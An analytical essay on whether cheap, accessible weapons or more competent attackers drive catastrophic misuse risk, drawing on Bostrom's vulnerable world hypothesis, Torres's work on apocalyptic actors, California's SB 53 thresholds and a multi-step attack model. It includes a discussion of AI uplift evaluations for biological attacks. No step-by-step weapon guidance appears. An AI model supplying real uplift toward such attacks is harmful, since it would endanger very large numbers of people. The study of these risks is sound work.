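# Accessible Tools or Better Goal-Seeking: What Drives the Risk of Catastrophic Misuse

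## Intent, goal-seeking and tools

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause very large-scale harm, meaning mass deaths unless otherwise specified. It requires a tool that can do this much damage and a person competent enough to carry out a workable plan with it. People who study the risk disagree about which matters more, powerful tools becoming cheap and easy to obtain or malicious users becoming better at pursuing their goals.

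An attacker can have a powerful tool without being good at pursuing a goal, or the reverse. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines a world of "very easy nukes", where any "halfwit" can build a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Such a person needs no patience and hardly any plan. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) recounts how Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge against his town, armoured a bulldozer, fitted it with cameras and, in June 2004, spent more than two hours demolishing buildings while the police failed to stop him. Heemeyer had patience and a plan, but his tool was a bulldozer, and he was the only person who died.

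The accessibility claim is that cheap, powerful, widely available tools are the main source of catastrophic misuse risk. If it is right, risk should rise as tools become easier to obtain, even if the people who want to do harm get no better at planning or execution, and more of the worst attacks should come from people without special ability. The goal-seeking claim is that the main source is malicious users getting better at planning and execution. On this view, harm could rise sharply without any new tools, because better planners would do more harm with the tools already on sale. A newly cheap weapon would change little as long as most people who want it choose poor plans or give up halfway.

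Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recently made a statement close to the accessibility claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing most individual bad actors as disturbed people who behave irrationally, and suggesting that the unskilled ones might have had the most to gain from AI that makes killing easier. He also mentions evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. This evidence fits the claim less well, since people with training have less to gain from a tool that requires none.

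### How large a catastrophe is

Legislators and philosophers set very different thresholds for catastrophe. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models. The statute, reproduced online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same figures. An earlier Assembly analysis, of an older draft, gives a figure of more than 100 people, so legislators halved the casualty threshold before the bill became law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds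 as SB 53.

SB 53 also covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a person closely directs the model seems to fall outside this definition, so the statutory term only partly overlaps with catastrophic misuse.

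Bostrom sets a far higher threshold. He defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In a world of just over eight billion people, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths, roughly 25 million times the casualty threshold in SB 53. What philosophers call an existential catastrophe is worse still, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The people who might attempt such things also differ in the scale of harm they intend. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes those who aim to kill a large part of humanity from those who aim to destroy civilization, to set off global violence or to cause extinction.

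Unless a source sets another threshold, catastrophic misuse below means misuse that kills thousands of people or more, whether or not civilization survives. The choice of threshold matters to the dispute. The Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people in 1995, used ordinary means and passed the threshold in SB 53. Tools for attacks on that scale have been accessible for decades, so the rarity of such attacks presumably has more to do with intent or competence. No ordinary means could kill a billion people, so at Bostrom's scale attackers lack a suitable tool, almost by definition.

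### What makes a tool accessible

Accessibility is how little money, skill, time, material and permission a person needs to obtain and use a tool. A tool can require little of one and a lot of another, so a low price doesn't mean that many people can use it. A second-hand violin costs less than a telephone, needs few supplies, and can be bought by anyone, but learning to play a concerto on it takes years of practice. Books shorten those years only a little, because much of the ability is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

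Often a single requirement is the main obstacle, and easing the others changes little. That obstacle may be permission, which includes licences, background checks and a supplier's right to refuse a sale. It may also be materials, which can be scarce even when the science is public. Bostrom notes that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. People can also make up for a lack of one requirement with another, for example by hiring someone with the skill they lack or by working patiently on a small budget. A drop in price is therefore evidence of greater accessibility only where price was holding people back.

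Accessibility is also separate from destructive power, since a weapon can become easier to obtain without becoming more deadly. The accessibility claim involves both, because it is about tools that are cheap and powerful.

### What the actor contributes

Intent is wanting to cause the harm, regardless of one's competence or tools. A willing actor is a person or group that would cause mass harm if it had the means. Many violent people do not fit this definition. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Most terrorists and most states likewise have goals that require the human species to survive. Torres is discussing human extinction, however, and more actors would be willing to cause mass deaths short of that. Torres also describes people who become dangerous only once the means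 are available, including apocalyptic believers and school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before dying. Under the definition above, these people are already willing actors, perhaps years before any attempt.

Goal-seeking, which philosophers call instrumental rationality, is how well an actor chooses and carries out means to its own ends. In *Agential Risks*, Torres defines intelligence in nearly the same terms, as "the ability to acquire the means necessary to achieve one's ends", and adds that the definition leaves the ends open. Someone with a monstrous aim can therefore be excellent at planning. Under this definition, obtaining a tool is also something that people do well or badly. This complicates the whole dispute, because a person who becomes a better goal-seeker will find more tools accessible even if the tools haven't changed.

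Uplift is the extra success an actor has with a tool compared with what it could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure it for AI models, against a baseline of what a determined user can already do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. Their measure is a ratio,

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI,

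so that 1 means no uplift and 5 means that users perform five times as well. If a person could not do the task at all unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a flag that AI has turned an incapable actor into a viable threat. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a similar ratio for hacking, the probability of a successful attack with AI over the probability without it.

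A ratio does not show the starting probability. A fivefold gain can take an attacker from a 10 per cent chance of success to 50 per cent, which is alarming, or from one in a million to five in a million, which is much less so. The choice of baseline also matters. SB 53 contains a rough legal counterpart to this baseline, excluding risks from information that a model gives out if people can find substantially the same information in a public source other than such a model.

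### Benevolence, intelligence and power

*Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020), a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, combines these pieces in a framework for considering what happens when an actor gains more benevolence, intelligence or power. Benevolence is how well the actor's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future, with terrorists, dictators and sadists at the bottom of the scale. Intelligence covers any intellectual ability or factual belief that helps the actor make and carry out plans in line with its values, including rationality, foresight and knowledge of the world. Power covers everything else that helps the actor carry out its plans, such as wealth, political influence, persuasiveness or physical force.

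Both intelligence and power help an actor carry out a plan, but intelligence can also change which plan the actor chooses, while power mostly changes how far the chosen plan gets. MichaelA and JustinShovelain illustrate this with a group on an island that has a lush forest, where everyone should go, and a pit of lava. A kind but confused leader may march the group into the lava, believing the forest is there. More food and stamina would only get the group to the lava sooner, whereas better reasoning might make the leader turn back.

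If a leader wants the group to end up in the lava, better reasoning makes things worse. The post concludes that making an actor more intelligent can be harmful below some threshold of benevolence, because the actor's plans become "well-guided towards bad goals". Giving an actor more power can be harmful below some combined threshold of benevolence and intelligence, since power can also speed up well-meant mistakes. The post does not specify either threshold, and how benevolent an actor must be for more intelligence to be safe depends on what the actor learns. For example, a merely self-interested military might safely study global priorities but not biotechnology.

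Below the framework's thresholds, the more intelligence or power an actor has, the more harm an increase in the other does. That is a reason to doubt that either claim in the dispute over tools and goal-seeking can be settled without knowing the level of the other factor. The framework gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not show which increase is worse.

The post's categories also don't line up exactly with accessibility and goal-seeking. One of its examples of raising intelligence is helping terrorists understand biotechnology, which could equally be described as lowering the skill barrier around a biological weapon. Carl Shulman commented under the post that "power" suggests an all-purpose resource, while many resources help only with particular goals or at particular levels of competence. His examples were benign, such as reproducible science, which rewards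 researchers who get real results. Aird agreed and revised the post to make this clearer. The point also applies to weapons, since some tools may help people who plan badly the most, while others may be nearly useless to anyone but an expert.

### Two worlds

Torres's best-known illustration of how intent affects risk, in *Who would destroy the world?*, compares two worlds. In world A, virtually every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy everything. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Judged by the weapons alone, world B is safer. But if world A is full of peaceniks and world B is full of psychopaths, world B is more dangerous.

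The example makes a good case that intent can outweigh access. It does not support the goal-seeking claim, because Torres leaves open whether the psychopaths can plan well. It also requires the inhabitants of the safe world to be extraordinarily peaceful. In the earlier version in *Agential Risks*, they "almost never" resort to violence, which may not be peaceful enough when everyone has weapons of this kind. If one person in a billion were an exception, a population of ten billion would include ten people with such weapons who were willing to use them.

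Good intentions also do not prevent accidents. Torres supposes that 500 people have access to a doomsday button and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance of disaster within the decade is then about 99 per cent. Accidents differ from misuse, which is deliberate, but they remain a risk of wide access however kind people become.

### What a fair comparison requires

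Torres's two worlds differ in both weapons and inhabitants, and the two attackers described at the start differ in nearly every way. Some sympathetic residents said that Heemeyer went out of his way not to injure anyone, so the low death toll is weak evidence about what a methodical person could do with ordinary tools. A fair comparison would hold intent fixed, vary one factor and estimate how much expected harm changes.

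Anterola and colleagues supply a convenient formula. For a given type of attack, expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. They take it from earlier work on risk modelling and use it to compare the safety thresholds of AI companies. They describe their own numbers for hacking as illustrative, but the formula suits any kind of attack. The figures below are invented. The number of willing actors and the deadliness of the weapon stay the same throughout.

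| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Tool easier to obtain and use | 20 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 400 |
| Users plan better | 10 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Both changes | 20 | 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The two changes add 300 and 400 expected deaths a year separately, but 1,900 together. There is no rule for attributing the extra 1,200 to the tool or to the planning. The extra deaths arise because the gains multiply. This would be expected, for example, in a chain model, where an attack succeeds only if all of its steps succeed, if the two changes help with different steps.

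Easier tools and better planning each affect more than one term of the formula. Easier tools raise the chance of success, and also the number of attempts, because some willing actors who had held back for lack of means now try. Better planning can raise both the chance of success and the harm per success. It might also lower the number of attempts, if some actors see more clearly that mass killing would not get them what they want.

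Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. At Columbine High School in 1999, two students killed 13 people, but their largest bombs failed to explode. Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the bombs had worked. The attackers had the intent, but the bombs' failure can be attributed either to the tool or to the people who built it. The choice is partly a matter of convention, so an analyst can use the case to support either claim.

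It is also impossible to say whether cheaper tools or better judgement matters more without specifying how much each changes, because there is no natural way to equate a tenfold fall in a tool's price with a given improvement in someone's judgement. The most practical choice is to compare the changes likely over the same few years. In that comparison, a factor with a large effect per unit can still matter little if it hardly changes.

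## The argument that a cheap enough weapon is enough

The accessibility claim looks strongest when tools change enormously and people don't change at all. Bostrom builds such a case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

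### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery instead of scarce fissile material.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and other people would soon have had the same idea. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but many idle physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating the materials would have meant removing glass, metal and batteries from the economy. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left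 who can assemble a bomb.

Nobody in the story becomes a better planner. A genius is the first to see the possibility, but soon any inventive science student can work it out, and using the result takes even less ability.

### The premises

Bostrom's argument has four premises:

1. Someone discovers a technology that is both very destructive and very easy to use.
2. The population is large, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now.
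3. A small fraction of people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every attempt.

He concludes that if all four hold, the devastation of civilization is extremely likely. He calls the combination of varied motives, limited policing and weak global governance the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the present world order.

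The conclusion follows mostly from large numbers. Suppose that n people are able to use the weapon and that each independently has a probability p of doing so. The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p stays at one in a million while n grows, the chance is about 1 per cent when 10,000 people have the ability, 63 per cent when a million do and over 99 per cent when five million do.

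Bostrom himself thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. This is his judgement, and he does not derive it from surveys or crime records. The motives he considers include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Coordinating attacks on several hundred cities would take formidable planning, but several hundred of these people acting separately would do the same damage if each destroyed one city.

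The premise about policing matters because punishment does not deter people who will accept any consequence, so the police would have to stop them beforehand. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, while software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance, but one that other considerations might outweigh. He also leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

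Making people less destructive would reduce the risk only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to use such a weapon, would reduce the risk of devastation by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilization, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, halving the residual prevents devastation in about 0.3 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent, of the cases where it would otherwise occur. If the uncertainty covers six, the figure is 5 per cent.

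The same arithmetic applies to access, although Bostrom does not say so. Halving the number of people who can use the weapon also halves the number of attackers, so it brings the same modest benefit. But a single discovery could multiply the number of people able to kill a million others by a thousand, while the share of people who want to do so, or the planning ability of the average person, probably changes much more slowly. This difference favours the accessibility claim.

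### Yudkowsky's quip

Bostrom asks what would happen if a terrible weapon became easy to make. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further with "Moore's Law for Mad Science", a quip that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. It isn't based on measurements. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* describes it as a tongue-in-cheek tribute to Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep growing at a regular rate.

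Taken literally, it has a consequence that follows from the rarity of very high IQ scores. The table below assumes that IQ is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that the world population stays at eight billion, and that one person in a million is willing, regardless of IQ. The starting threshold of 160 is arbitrary.

| Minimum IQ | Years elapsed | People at or above it | Willing people among them |
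|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
| 145 | 22.5 | 11 million | 11 |
| 130 | 45 | 180 million | 180 |
| 115 | 67.5 | 1.3 billion | 1,300 |

The threshold falls at a constant rate, but the first 15-point drop multiplies the number of capable people by more than 40. A world that had been safe for a long time could become dangerous within a generation, even if nobody's intelligence or intentions changed.

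The quip implies that tools can substitute for competence, so a user needs one less point of IQ for every point the tool supplies. Photography roughly followed this pattern, as cameras took over the calculations that photographers used to make. But IQ is only part of goal-seeking, and lowering the minimum IQ would make little difference if scarce materials were the main obstacle.

A forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, takes the idea seriously but calls it vague. For example, it would be very odd if the threshold had fallen at the same rate in the eleventh century as in the twentieth. The post suggests that the rate depends mostly on economic growth, in which case lifting people out of poverty would make the problem worse. It also contrasts the law with Bostrom's hypothesis, in which he only asks what would happen if nuclear weapons were cheap and pocket-sized. The law implies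 that their price and size are actually falling, and that trend needs evidence.

### How many people would do it

Torres complained in 2016 that people who study existential risk had hardly discussed who would destroy the world if they had the means. In two 2018 papers, Torres counted anyone who would press a button that instantly killed all humans as an apocalyptic agent, and described four types of people who might press it. Some believers want to hasten a prophesied apocalypse. Some moral philosophers think only preventing suffering matters, and might conclude that a world without people is better than any world with them. Radical environmentalists may regard humanity as a plague. The fourth type is loners with private grievances, such as one of the Columbine attackers, who wrote in his diary about wanting to kill mankind.

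The typology shows that such motives exist but not how common they are. The button also removes every practical difficulty, whereas most real methods take months of preparation, during which a person may lose interest, get caught or recover from whatever caused the wish. Easier weapons would reduce these difficulties, so people whose destructive moods last only an afternoon would also become a risk. The number of willing actors therefore depends partly on the tool, which makes it hard to estimate from the behaviour of people who had only difficult tools.

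Surveys reach far more people than case studies. Psychologists have developed a survey scale to measure the "need for chaos". *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* follows earlier work in defining this need as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures. The earlier researchers see it as a mindset that arises from personality and circumstances together, rather than a stable trait. It may develop when people who care a lot about status feel rejected or marginalized, or when people with status feel they are losing it.

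This attitude is very different from wanting mass deaths. Someone who hopes to rise in a new order needs other people to survive in it, and many who want institutions to fall might be horrified by a single killing. If just 1 per cent of the world's population had a strong need for chaos, that would be 80 million people, 10,000 times as many as one in a million. Attacks meant to kill thousands are so rare that either very few of these people would act on the attitude or nearly all of them lack the means, and researchers cannot determine which from a questionnaire.

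People who have actually tried are better evidence of intent, though few of them were apocalyptic agents. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* gives the example of RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that sought to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of environmentalist revolutionaries. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and concluded that they expected other people to cause the apocalypse. They hoped to survive it, rebuild and hold power in Japan, although Aum is often treated as the standard case of a group that wanted to end the world. Both groups planned to be among the survivors. Even so, if the standard is willingness to cause thousands of deaths, RISE clearly met it, and Aum probably did too, since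 it also sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Counting only those who tried leaves out people deterred by the difficulty. One way around this is to look at people who already control something deadly. In 2015 a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings deliberately crashed his plane, killing all 150 people on board. The world has a few hundred thousand airline pilots, so even one such case is a rate above one in a million, even though employers screen pilots. This is a crude estimate from a single case, and a man who kills 149 others in his suicide might not want to kill a million. Still, it suggests that Bostrom's figure is not wildly high for people who would kill a few hundred strangers if it were easy. There is much less evidence about people who would knowingly end civilization, and the true fraction could be far smaller.

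### Why bioterrorism has been rare

Bioterrorist attacks have been extremely rare and have killed few people. Some biosecurity researchers attribute this mainly to technological limits. They think many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, so the low death toll so far does not suggest that few people would die then. Feltes (2021) reports that academics and analysts traditionally consider terrorism with high-impact chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unlikely because such weapons are hard to acquire. This reason would no longer apply if they became easy to acquire.

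Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) lend this view some support in *Existential Terrorism*. They find that several terrorist and other violent groups have shown interest in causing existential harm, but that their ambition has "historically vastly outweighed their capability". A lack of ability held those particular groups back, and some performed poorly even with considerable resources.

The opposing view is that few people want indiscriminate slaughter. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, the motivation to wipe out humankind is by no means common among terrorists. Most violent groups have political aims that killing at random would defeat. Apocalyptic language can mislead readers about a group's aims, because groups such as Islamic State have used it partly to attract and keep members, and how much they use it has varied with their fortunes.

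The two views differ on what people who have never attempted an attack would do if an easier weapon were available. The historical record can't settle this, because difficulty and lack of interest would both result in few attempts. The views are also more compatible than they seem. Even 8,000 potential mass murderers, an enormous number, would be a tiny share of humanity. The opposing view can therefore be right about nearly everyone and there could still be enough attackers for Bostrom's argument to hold, unless the number of willing people is close to zero.

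### Hanson's objections and other replies

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), by the economist Robin Hanson, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. People in the technology industry were warning at the time that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. Hanson was sceptical, and had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

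He also cited Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg. Kelly, a technology writer, claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Kelly's claim is harder to check. The Germanwings crash does not clearly refute it, because an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre might have killed as many people two centuries ago.

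These objections damage Yudkowsky's law, which asserts a trend. They weaken Bostrom's argument much less, and Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable. Past trends are also weak evidence about a sudden discovery. A chart of explosive power drawn in 1938 would not have predicted Hiroshima. But if a century of fast technical progress has hardly increased what one person can do, it seems less likely that the next few decades will bring a black ball as easy to make as the weapon in the story.

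In reply to Sandberg's point about cost, a reader argued that thieves do not pay to develop or maintain a weapon, and cited the nuclear weapons left in eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse. This is right in principle, but Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, so stealing one is presumably not easy either.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He thinks extreme scenarios that call for more governance are hard to weigh against equally extreme scenarios that call for less, and that existing institutions handle them especially badly. He also criticizes Bostrom for looking for new advantages of strong governance but not new disadvantages. This is a serious objection to freedom tags, but it doesn't refute the claim that a weapon that is easy enough to make would be disastrous without them.

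In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people and that analysts should ask what turns someone into a member of it. One cause he identifies is totalitarianism. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a surveillance system that became oppressive would create more of the people it was meant to catch. The novel shows that this is imaginable but is not evidence of how often it happens, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

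Ćirković also doubts that drawing balls at random is a good model of invention, since technologies build on one another and experts can partly map where the dangerous ones lie. A contributor to an online discussion, *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, adds that some inventions make others safer, as a century of medical advances has reduced the risk of a pandemic caused by people. Bostrom allows for this, because in his account a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable. But the argument then depends on how quickly defences develop relative to weapons, which the story of the glass and the battery leaves out.

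### Whether any existing weapon qualifies

Nuclear weapons are destructive enough but far too difficult to make, and only nine states have them. Guns, vehicles and fire are easy to use but not destructive enough. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. If 8,000 people each used an easy weapon once, each would have to kill about 150,000 people on average to reach that threshold. No tool on general sale is nearly that destructive.

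One participant in the online discussion claims that relatively easy weapons of mass destruction already exist and that laws and policing have adapted to them. The participant doesn't name any, and it is hard to think of one that is easy in the thought experiment's sense. Hacking tools are cheap and widely available, and Bostrom notes that some hackers have disabled city services for ransom. But their attacks are much less destructive than a nuclear explosion, and he thinks far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. He worries most about biology, because an agent that spreads from person to person could multiply the effect of a single release. Laboratory evidence is needed to determine how close an untrained person could come to using one.

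The requirements are lower if the concern is thousands of deaths rather than a billion. A weapon that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic the first time anyone used it, so a residual of one person might be enough. At that scale, the argument therefore applies to a wider range of weapons, including some that would pose no threat to civilization.

A weapon can also be accessible without being trivially easy to make. Bostrom describes "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably escape, although well-resourced terrorist organizations would become much more dangerous. He then supposes that the same team could, in the same time, make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Because one success would then be enough, he expects civilization to last only a few years.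 A weapon that is harder to make can therefore pose as much risk if it is destructive enough.

Competence matters much more in these intermediate cases than in the original story. Five people who will spend a year on mass murder have to find one another, keep the secret and finish the work, and they can fail at any step. Needing helpers is itself an obstacle. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* includes the argument that large projects have always needed many people's labour, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. AI could weaken this protection by doing the helpers' work. The page also gives the counterargument that this identifies an effect but not its strength.

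A new weapon might also be difficult to use at first and become easy later. Bostrom thinks there could be several years in which only specialists with the right equipment could use it. If there were 10,000 of these specialists and one person in a million were willing to use the weapon, the chance that any of them would be willing is about 1 per cent. Careful screening of laboratory staff could lower that chance further during those years, but would do little once people outside the laboratories could use the weapon too.

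## A model of how competence and difficulty combine

Five people who spend a year building a weapon can fail at many steps, and how often they fail depends on both their competence and the task's difficulty. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg, whose chart of weapon lethality Hanson cited, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson combine both factors in one model. They wanted to know whether the many people with few resources or a handful of powerful actors pose the greater biological risk. Their mathematics isn't specific to biology, so the model can be applied to any attack that takes several steps.

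### The chain

In the model, an actor who already intends harm has to get through N steps, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. The steps are independent, so passing one does not change the odds at the next. If the chance of passing each step is p, the chance of passing all of them is

pᴺ.

An actor with an even chance at each of six steps gets through the whole chain one time in 64.

The chance p rises with the actor's power, x. Since this one number determines the odds, it has to cover skill and judgement as well as money and equipment, which makes it broader than "power" in the framework of MichaelA and JustinShovelain. The chance follows an S-shaped curve:

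p(x) = ½ + ½ tanh[s(x − x₀)].

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so p rises from 0 to 1. The constant x₀ is the difficulty of the step, and an actor whose power equals x₀ has an even chance of success. The constant s sets how steep the curve is. A steep curve describes a task like clearing a high-jump bar, where a slight lack of ability means nearly certain failure, while a shallow curve describes a task like a pub quiz, which weaker teams sometimes win.

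Powerful actors are rare. Sandberg and Nelson assume that power follows a power law, in which the number of actors at power x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. If a is 3, for example, actors with ten times the power are a thousand times rarer. Multiplying the number of actors by their chance of success gives the successes to expect at each level of power:

successes at x ∝ x⁻ᵃ × p(x)ᴺ.

The first factor favours weak actors, because there are many more of them, and the second favours strong actors. Only the second depends on N, so each extra step shifts the balance towards strong actors.

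Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As attacks require fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source. When some steps are harder than others, who can succeed depends most on the hardest one. These results come from a model, and there have been too few biological attacks to test it.

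### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 weak actors and 10 strong ones all attempt an attack. A weak actor passes each step with probability 0.1 and a strong one with probability 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow from the formulas if strong actors have ten times the power of weak ones, a is 3, the difficulty lies midway between the two groups, and the steepness is chosen suitably.

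| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Share from weak actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |

Weak actors account for more than nine in ten successes when there are two steps, but almost none when there are six. The two groups account for equal shares when the strong actors' ninefold advantage at each step offsets their being a thousand times fewer. This happens when 9ᴺ = 1,000, so N is about 3.1 steps.

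Ten times as many weak actors would raise the crossover by only about one step, because each additional step reduces their successful attacks by roughly a factor of ten relative to those of strong actors. The crossover also depends on whether one counts attacks or deaths. If an attack by a strong actor killed ten times as many people as one by a weak actor, the two groups would cause equal numbers of deaths at about two steps instead of three.

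The most likely perpetrator of an attack today can be a strong actor even if weak actors could add far more risk once attacks become much easier. In the table, going from six steps to one adds fewer than four successes by strong actors and about a thousand by weak ones.

### Better users or fewer steps

To compare the two claims, suppose that weak actors become more competent and their chance of success at each of the six steps doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Alternatively, suppose that a new tool removes two of the steps for everyone.

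| Change | Weak actors | Strong actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 5.31 | 5.32 |
| Weak actors twice as good at every step | 0.64 | 5.31 | 5.95 |
| Two steps removed for everyone | 1.00 | 6.56 | 7.56 |

Doubling the weak actors' success rate at each step multiplies their expected successes by 2⁶, or 64. Removing two steps multiplies them by 10², or 100. Both changes add little in absolute terms because the weak actors start with only 0.01 expected successes, so even a hundredfold increase brings them to just one. Removing two steps raises the strong actors' overall success rate by less than a quarter, but this adds more expected successes (1.25) than the weak actors gain (0.99).

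In general, multiplying an actor's chance at each of N steps by g multiplies its overall chance by gᴺ, as long as no step becomes better than certain. Removing k steps multiplies the overall chance by (1/p)ᵏ. The two changes are worth the same when

gᴺ = (1/p)ᵏ.

For the weak actors, multiplying the chance of success at each of six steps by 2.15 would help as much as removing two steps. Multiplying it by 1.47, from 10 per cent to about 15, would help as much as removing one. Small gains in competence matter more in longer chains. With twelve steps, going from 10 to 12 per cent at each would help about as much as removing a step. Removing a step gives the largest proportional gain to the actors least likely to complete it.

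The gap between 100 and 64 does not support the accessibility claim, because doubling a success rate and removing two steps are different kinds of change, and the size of each was chosen arbitrarily. Tripling the success rate would have given 729. The formulas do show that modest improvements compound if they reach every step in the chain, whereas a tool that helps at only one step has to help a great deal there to have a comparable effect.

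*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) applies this to data from an experiment in which OpenAI asked 100 people to write answers to five tasks, each roughly matching one step of a biological attack. Half had only the internet and half also had a chatbot, and experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, drew one at random for each step, multiplied the five together and repeated this 10,000 times. With a hypothetical 100,000 deaths per successful attack, the expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

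Those figures correspond to overall chances of 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from about 35 to 44 per cent would have the same effect, so a relative gain of just over a quarter at each step more than triples the overall chance.

Walsh's calculation is better as an illustration than as an estimate. He notes that OpenAI's team found no statistical difference between the two groups, so the multiplication may have amplified noise. The scores also rate written answers rather than the chance of carrying out the plan, which Walsh acknowledges by calling them a proxy. Finally, the chatbot was early by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

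### Telling the two apart

OpenAI's chatbot was a tool that only some people had, but it was available for all five tasks, and in Walsh's calculation its effect looks just like an increase in the users' own competence. This is because the S-shaped curve depends on power and difficulty only through the difference x − x₀, so a tool that lowers the difficulty of every step by one unit has exactly the same effect as raising the actor's power by one unit.

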